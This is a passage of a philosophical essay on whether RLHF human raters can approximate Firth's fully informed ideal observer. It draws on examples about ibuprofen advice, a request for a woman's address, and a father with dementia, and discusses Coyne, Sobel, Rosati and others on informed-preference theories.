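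Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but a person still has to decide whether it was worth proving. Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, to choose the 68 he considered significant and difficult, and calls this method highly subjective. The ibuprofen question can't usefully be put into Lean, because someone would first have to write down everything relevant about the man and how much each thing matters.

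### Do experts judge values better?

When the pharmacist chooses the cautious answer, she relies partly on what she knows about ibuprofen and partly on how she weighs a risk against convenience. Write p for the chance that the friendly answer leads to a kidney injury, h for how bad the injury would be, and b for the benefit of a short and reassuring answer. She should prefer the cautious answer if

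p × h > b.

A pharmacist's training helps her estimate p, the probability of injury. Suppose two pharmacists agree that p is 1%. One thinks the injury would be 50 times as bad as losing the short, friendly answer, so the expected harm (p × h) is half the benefit of that answer (b), and she chooses it. The other thinks the injury would be 200 times as bad, so the expected harm is twice the benefit, and she chooses the cautious answer. They could study the drug for years without resolving this disagreement.

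There is a good case that experts are better judges of h as well. A nurse who works with dialysis patients knows what the treatment is like for them, which brings her closer to omnipercipience, and most of us would ask her before asking a stranger. People who have dealt with many similar cases may also have learned to notice things that others overlook.

Experience can also distort judgement. A kidney specialist mostly sees people whose kidneys have failed, and rarely those who took ibuprofen for a week and were fine, so she may overestimate the drug's risk. Professions also have their own values. A doctor may think that a fall on the stairs is worse for a father with dementia than a year in a place he hates, but nothing in her medical training shows that she is right. A lawyer rating answers about whether someone needs a lawyer has a stake in the answer. Kawall requires the ideal observer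 to be virtuous, which would be unnecessary if knowing the facts were enough.

HealthBench offers a little evidence that physicians disagree partly over values. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort its criteria into factual, procedural and normative (calling for a value judgement). Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording. The effect was tiny, explaining about 1% of the variation, and the AI models agreed only moderately about which criteria were normative. The HealthBench paper also lists risk tolerance and communication style, which aren't medical facts, among the reasons for disagreement.

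Coyne argues that the right choice of raters depends on what their judgements are for. If a company treats ratings as evidence about a factual matter, it should choose raters for what they know, and their agreement is a sign that they have found the answer. If it wants raters to make decisions on the public's behalf, it should choose them at random or make them representative, and a pharmacist's years of experience would earn no extra say. Agreement would be a poor test of these decisions, because people may reasonably weigh risks differently, and a panel of doctors might agree only because they share a professional outlook.

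He recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing suitable raters for each. In the ibuprofen example, pharmacists could judge whether the claims are true and how likely the man is to come to harm. A broader group could then read their findings and decide which answer is better to give him. A point system like HealthBench's can combine the two jobs. If a physician gave an answer eight points for warning about the kidneys and two for being easy to read, she would be judging how much each matters as well as what is medically sound.

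A company might instead look for experts in ethics itself, but they would be hard to identify. It can test a pharmacist with questions that have known answers, whereas anyone who writes the answer key for a test of moral judgement has already decided which moral views are correct. For a similar reason, Firth did not require his observer to know ethical facts.

Splitting the work seems the better plan, although the two jobs overlap. A pharmacist who reports whether an answer leaves out anything important must first decide what counts as important.

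## Whether the gap can be closed or only narrowed

Suppose a company gives its raters every kind of help available. It hires pharmacists to compare medical answers, shows them passages from the medical literature, and has an AI critic point out what each answer leaves out. These raters know far more than the woman who preferred the friendly ibuprofen answer, but they still don't know whether the man takes a diuretic.

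Whether the company has closed the gap between its raters and Firth's observer depends on which of three things it wanted to achieve:

- The rater knows every non-ethical fact, as Firth's observer does.
- The rater knows every verdict-changing fact for the comparison in front of her, so nothing else she could learn would alter her choice.
- The rater knows more than she did before.

Nobody will ever know every non-ethical fact, and raters don't need to. Raters' knowledge is fairly easy to improve, and in some experiments quotations, debates and practice all made people more accurate. It is much less clear whether raters can know every fact that would change their verdicts.

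Sometimes they can. If a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words and one output has 300, a rater who has read both probably has all the facts she needs. To state the condition exactly, write K for the facts she knows and R(K) for the output she prefers when she knows them. She has every verdict-changing fact if

R(K + F) = R(K) for every set F of true facts that she doesn't know.

F has to be a set because, as Firth's engaged couple showed, a fact may matter only in combination with another.

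### An argument that raters can't close the gap

Someone who thinks that raters will always fall short could argue as follows:

1. Raters' choices justify a training target only so far as they indicate what a fully informed judge would prefer.
2. They indicate this only if no fact that the raters lack would change their verdict.
3. For many comparisons, some fact that they lack would change it.
4. No help available to raters supplies all such facts.

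If all four claims are true, companies are often training models on choices that don't justify the target, and better-equipped raters won't solve the problem. I think the fourth claim is the strongest, and the other three need to be qualified.

### What the ratings are for

Under the first claim, a rater's choice is evidence of what a better-placed judge would say. But Coyne describes two other jobs raters might be doing, extending the designers' judgement and exercising authority, and each requires different information.

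Raters extend the designers' judgement when they choose as the company's own staff would if the staff had time to look at every output. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning it to "our preferences", and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such a rater needs to know the company's instructions and how its staff decided similar cases, but she doesn't need to know pharmacology. If the staff would have picked the friendly ibuprofen answer, a pharmacist who picked the cautious one would have lowered her agreement score.

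Few designers want raters to copy their mistakes. Coyne points out that designers may prefer whatever is actually harmless. A rater who extends that preference to new cases has to find out what is harmless, so she needs the medical facts.

Raters exercise authority when they settle a question on behalf of the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. One of his examples is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the decision about whether to answer needs democratic input.

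Raters with authority may seem not to need any information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses an example from the philosopher David Enoch that helps explain why. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to match the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would still be right and there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, if these raters' choice settles the matter, it is hard to see what they could get wrong.

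Sobel's answer concerns what is good for a person. Someone may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel argues that this desire is, in a sense, not for the thing as it really is. The same could be said of a representative who votes for an output because she wrongly thinks it is accurate. She has authority over the decision, but she hasn't really chosen that output. Coyne also mentions the political philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, which hear the evidence before they vote. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly selected.

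Ratings can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song. For this, a company can use people who know the community's views well, or a representative sample, whose members need to know only their own opinions. Giving the sample a lot of extra information could make it less useful, because its members would no longer be typical.

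If a company doesn't tell its raters what standard to apply, they will apply different ones. Coyne notes that OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to use. One rater might try to follow company policy while another tries to work out what is true. They would need different facts, but the company would record their choices in the same way.

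The first claim is therefore too broad. It doesn't apply to most choices about tone or offensiveness, and it applies only partly when raters have authority. But it holds for ratings of whether an answer is accurate or would hurt the person who follows it. Coyne includes judgements about medication doses here, and the ibuprofen comparison largely belongs here too.

### A request for a woman's address

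Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a woman's home address. One output gives the address and the other politely refuses. A rater who knows nothing else prefers the refusal. The rater then learns that the woman's family is searching for her, and prefers the output with the address. Finally, the rater learns that the woman fled from the person asking, and prefers the refusal again.

This is a counterexample to the second claim, that raters' choices indicate what a fully informed judge would prefer only if no missing fact would change them. At the start, the rater lacked a verdict-changing fact, because learning about the family's search changed her mind. But her first choice was the same as her last one. To match the fully informed judge, she only needs the facts she lacks to leave her verdict unchanged when she learns all of them together:

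R(K + every other true fact) = R(K).

This condition is easier to meet than having every fact that would change a rater's verdict, because her verdict can change and then change back as she learns more. A cautious rater who knows very little may often meet it.

The example also shows that more information doesn't always improve a judge's decisions. The rater made a worse choice after she learned about the family's search.

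Whether she should have changed her mind depends on the odds. Suppose that giving the address to a relative the woman would be glad to hear from is worth 10, giving it to someone she fled from is worth −100, and refusing is worth 0. Let q be the share of searching relatives who are people the woman fled from. Giving the address is then worth, on average,

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q,

which is more than 0 only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. If q is really 5%, the average is 4.5, so the rater was right to switch and was simply unlucky this time. If q is 20%, the average is −12, and she would have done better to keep refusing. Perhaps the word "family" made her picture a worried mother, and she forgot that a violent husband is also family and may search harder than anyone.

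A judge who estimates the odds correctly can't expect to do worse by learning another fact, because she can always ignore it, but one who misreads the fact can do worse every time. Someone with an interest in the outcome can also choose which facts the judge hears. For example, the husband could truthfully tell the assistant that the woman's mother is worried sick and leave out why the woman left.

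Kawall suggests that people who disagree about a moral question should first make sure they all have the same information, and as much of what is relevant as possible. This would help when it supplies enough of the facts. But if a company told two raters only about the family's search, they might stop disagreeing because both now preferred the wrong output.

Coyne warns that companies can avoid responsibility by claiming to have deferred to experts or the public while keeping control themselves. A company that decides which facts its raters see has much of that control, even if it never overrules their judgments.

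### Ratings that are right on average

Even with this correction, the second claim sets too high a standard for a single choice. A rater who sometimes misses something important can still be worth listening to, just as a thermometer that is sometimes wrong by a degree still gives evidence of the temperature.

Coyne refers to a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet that supports using many such raters. If each one is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of raters grows. But adding raters can't make up for a fact that all of them lack, as the raters who trusted confident answers showed.

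For training, though, a rater may not need to be right about the particular person who wrote the prompt, because the model can't identify that person either. A company could use Kawall's distinction between right and justified acts and ask its raters which output is justified for an assistant that can't tell relatives from stalkers. To answer, Firth's observer would set aside its knowledge that this man was violent and consider how often people who make such requests are dangerous.

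A rater would then need an estimate of q, which she might get from people who run women's refuges or trace missing relatives, and would no longer need to know the truth about one man who has every reason to lie to her. Changing the question this way makes many missing facts harmless. But she could still be wrong about q, or about how bad it would be for the woman if the man found her, and many raters could share these mistakes.

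Some raters will notice a danger that others miss. Anyone who has left a violent partner would probably think of that danger as soon as she read the request for an address. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, a tradition in philosophy which holds that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them. Coyne concludes that a company using ratings as evidence of harm needs a wide range of raters, even if the mix doesn't match the population. The company could ask raters to explain their choices and show the explanations to the others, so that a majority vote doesn't discard what one rater noticed.

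### Noticing that a fact is missing

Raters can sometimes tell they are missing something. The rater with the address knows she doesn't know who is asking, and she could work out that this matters. A company could ask every rater to write down what information would change her mind. This would be cheap and would produce a list of facts for the company to look for or the model to ask about.

The list would include only facts she can think of. Someone who has never heard that combining diuretics and ibuprofen can be dangerous wouldn't write "whether he takes a diuretic". To her, a comparison in which she is missing such a fact looks the same as one in which she is missing nothing. She may feel just as sure of her choice in both, and people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in several of the experiments with search results and debates.

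Someone other than the raters would have to check how often missing facts change their verdicts. A company could pick 300 comparisons at random, have specialists investigate each one as thoroughly as they can, and count how many verdicts the raters would have reversed if they had known what the specialists found. If there were none, the company could be about 95% confident that missing facts reverse fewer than 1% of verdicts, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

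The specialists could consider only the facts they managed to find. If they learned that the woman's family was searching for her but not that she had fled from the man, they would record the rater's refusal as a mistake.

The third claim, that missing facts would change the verdict in many comparisons, depends on a number like this, which research has not yet provided. HealthBench's physicians disagreed more often when users had left out context, and AI judges changed which models they preferred when they were given information about the user. Neither result shows how many individual verdicts would have been reversed.

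The claim is about facts that are true of the user or the world, and including facts that are merely possible would exaggerate the number. For example, the 300-word summary would be the better output if a user who asked for 100 words had meant to type 1,000, but most people who ask for 100 words want 100 words. A rater who worried about every possibility of this kind would never choose anything.

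A reversed verdict may also do very little harm. If one output is worth 5.0 to the user and the other is worth 5.1, many small facts could change which is better, but the user loses only 0.1 if the rater chooses wrongly. An audit should therefore record how much worse the chosen output was as well as how often the choice was wrong. The ibuprofen and address comparisons matter more than their number suggests, because someone could lose a kidney or be put in danger if the rater chooses wrongly.

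### Facts that no search supplies

Search results, critics and experts mainly provide facts that somebody has already recorded. Raters may also need three kinds of fact that nobody has recorded: what will happen, what only the user knows, and what an experience is like.

When a rater compares two answers about whether to move a father into a care home, she must choose between them before anyone knows whether he will fall on the stairs or settle into the home. Researchers can give her a simulated outcome, but that is also only a prediction.

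However, even Firth's observer may not know whether the father will fall. If the fall is partly a matter of chance, there may be no fact about it in advance beyond, say, a 30% probability that it will happen. A rater who knew that probability would know as much about the fall as the observer did. Finding out the probability is hard but not impossible.

A user's private circumstances are different, because somebody already knows them. The rater can't ask the man about his other medicines, but the model can. It could also tell him not to take ibuprofen if he takes a "water tablet". The warning protects him if he does and otherwise adds only a few seconds of reading, so the rater can confidently prefer the answer that contains it without knowing whether he takes one. A company can reduce the number of facts its raters need by including outputs like this in the comparisons.

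This works when the user knows the answer and has no reason to hide it. The man looking for his wife will say that he is her brother. She could correct the lie, but she isn't part of the conversation. The model could still suggest that he ask the police to look for her, since they could find out whether she wants him to know where she is. But if the company collected enough information about everyone to know who had fled from whom, its records would endanger women in hiding.

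According to Sobel, what it would be like to live through something is also a fact. He imagines a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. Neither a nutritional table nor a good description of the taste would tell him that. Sobel thinks a fully informed person needs an accurate impression of what each option would be like, and he quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who required a forecast that was "emotional as well as intellectual".

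A company could choose raters who have nursed a parent with dementia, but it could hardly find anyone who knows what the home would be like for the father, because people with advanced dementia usually can't do this kind of work.

The fourth claim is therefore true. Help can close the gap when a comparison depends on the text of the outputs or on published facts, provided somebody finds the right ones. When it depends on one person's future, secrets or feelings, help can only narrow the gap, although a better question or a more careful set of outputs may make the missing facts irrelevant.

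### Could one person compare all the relevant experiences?

The difficulty discussed so far is getting facts to the rater. Some philosophers have argued that nobody could hold all the relevant experiences in mind and compare them, even with unlimited help. They were criticising the theory of well-being that says what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed about the lives open to her. But a rater judging which advice would be better for the father and daughter is attempting a small part of the same comparison, and Firth's observer has to make all of it.

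Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach was unworkable. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, outlines the argument as a series of options, none of which gives us a judge who can be relied on:

- If the judge hasn't lived the lives she compares, she may lack information that only living them would provide.
- If she lives them one after another, each life changes her, so she can't experience the next one as she would have without it.
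- If she forgets each life before she starts the next, she experiences each one properly, but she never has them all in mind together, and her verdicts at different times may conflict.

Sobel later illustrated the second problem with first kisses. Someone who had kissed many times couldn't experience another kiss the way a person who had never kissed anyone would.

The father's case is even harder. To experience the home as he would, a judge would have to be confused about where she was and why. While confused, she couldn't compare the experience with anything. Once her mind was clear enough to compare, she would be relying on a memory of being confused.

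Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises two further problems, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. One concerns the judge's personality. One person can try both liquorice and peach ice cream, because choosing between them doesn't change what sort of person you are. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of resolute insensitivity, you would normally have to be a certain sort of person already. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own left with which to prefer either.

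The other problem is that people may not care what their fully informed selves would want. An insensitive man could learn that a better-informed version of himself, who felt his friends' embarrassment, would want him to stop pointing out their faults. If he doesn't feel their embarrassment, this may not move him, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover would.

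A user can reasonably ask why the preference of a rater she doesn't know should count for her, even if the rater is well informed. Loeb (1995) criticises full-information theories in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, but grants that it is attractive to think that a person's good depends on something in herself. A rater who knew everything about care homes but cared less about promises than the daughter does might still make the wrong choice for the daughter.

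Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine the fully informed judge but doesn't prove that there couldn't be one. He also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the judge has to know everything about her options, rather than as much as she is capable of knowing. Gwern argues that Sobel's problems mostly disappear if we allow the judge to make mistakes. This is a good reply on behalf of raters, since a company doesn't need them to be perfect. It helps Firth less, because his observer's reactions are supposed to determine what is right and so can't be mistaken.

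Gwern also describes a proposal by Stephen Campbell, in which a judge compares lives two at a time and then combines the results into a ranking. Campbell accepts that the ranking would be rough, as a ranking of ice cream flavours would be. RLHF uses much the same method, with outputs in place of lives. Comparing in pairs gives the judge less to hold in mind at once, but she still has to hold two lives, and Sobel's first-kiss problem arises even with two.

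Other replies concern what the judge can remember and what she cares about. According to Gwern, Gerald Beaulieu argued that someone with a good enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. To answer Rosati's worry about whether people would care, Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) proposes treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. The insensitive man might then have a reason to listen if he would like to be kinder, but this wouldn't help a man who has no such ideal.

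Anton Tupa, whose 2006 thesis Gwern also discusses, goes further. He thinks a judge could assess a life correctly from facts that can be stated in words, without knowing what that life is like from the inside. If so, a rater who read a good enough report on the father would lack nothing. I doubt this is true in every case, for the same reason that a longer list of facts about the father wouldn't make a rater omnipercipient.

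Sobel also worried that removing a judge's limitations would remove some of what makes her a good judge. Murphy (1999) quotes his remark that the limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ben-Moshe similarly objects that Firth detaches his observer from "our human sensibilities". For example, someone who never got tired and had unlimited time might not understand what the daughter gives up to keep her promise. If so, a fully informed observer might not judge well, and a company would have a reason to prefer well-informed people to something closer to Firth's observer.

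In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, despite his own objections to them. He argued that we want an informed judge because a preference based on a false picture of an option isn't really a preference for that option. This applies to raters even if nobody could ever be fully informed, because each false belief a company corrects brings a rater's preference closer to being about the outputs as they really are.

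An informed judge could also use only some of its knowledge when deciding what the model should say. The philosopher Peter Railton holds that something is good for you if your fully informed self would want you to want it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what this self could reasonably want you to want depends on what it could reliably convey to you. Suppose Firth's observer knew that the father would settle after five weeks. If a chatbot simply told the daughter this, she would have no good reason to believe it. The best answer might therefore explain how people with dementia usually settle and suggest a trial stay. A rater could recognise this as good advice without knowing how this father would get on.

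Some comparisons may have no right answer even when all the facts are known. One reader of Gwern's post suggested that if some fully informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, we should regard the two lives as incomparable. If this is true of keeping the father at home and finding him a good care home, the raters could learn everything and still disagree. In a reward model fitted to their choices, a higher score for one answer would mean only that more of the raters the company happened to hire preferred it.
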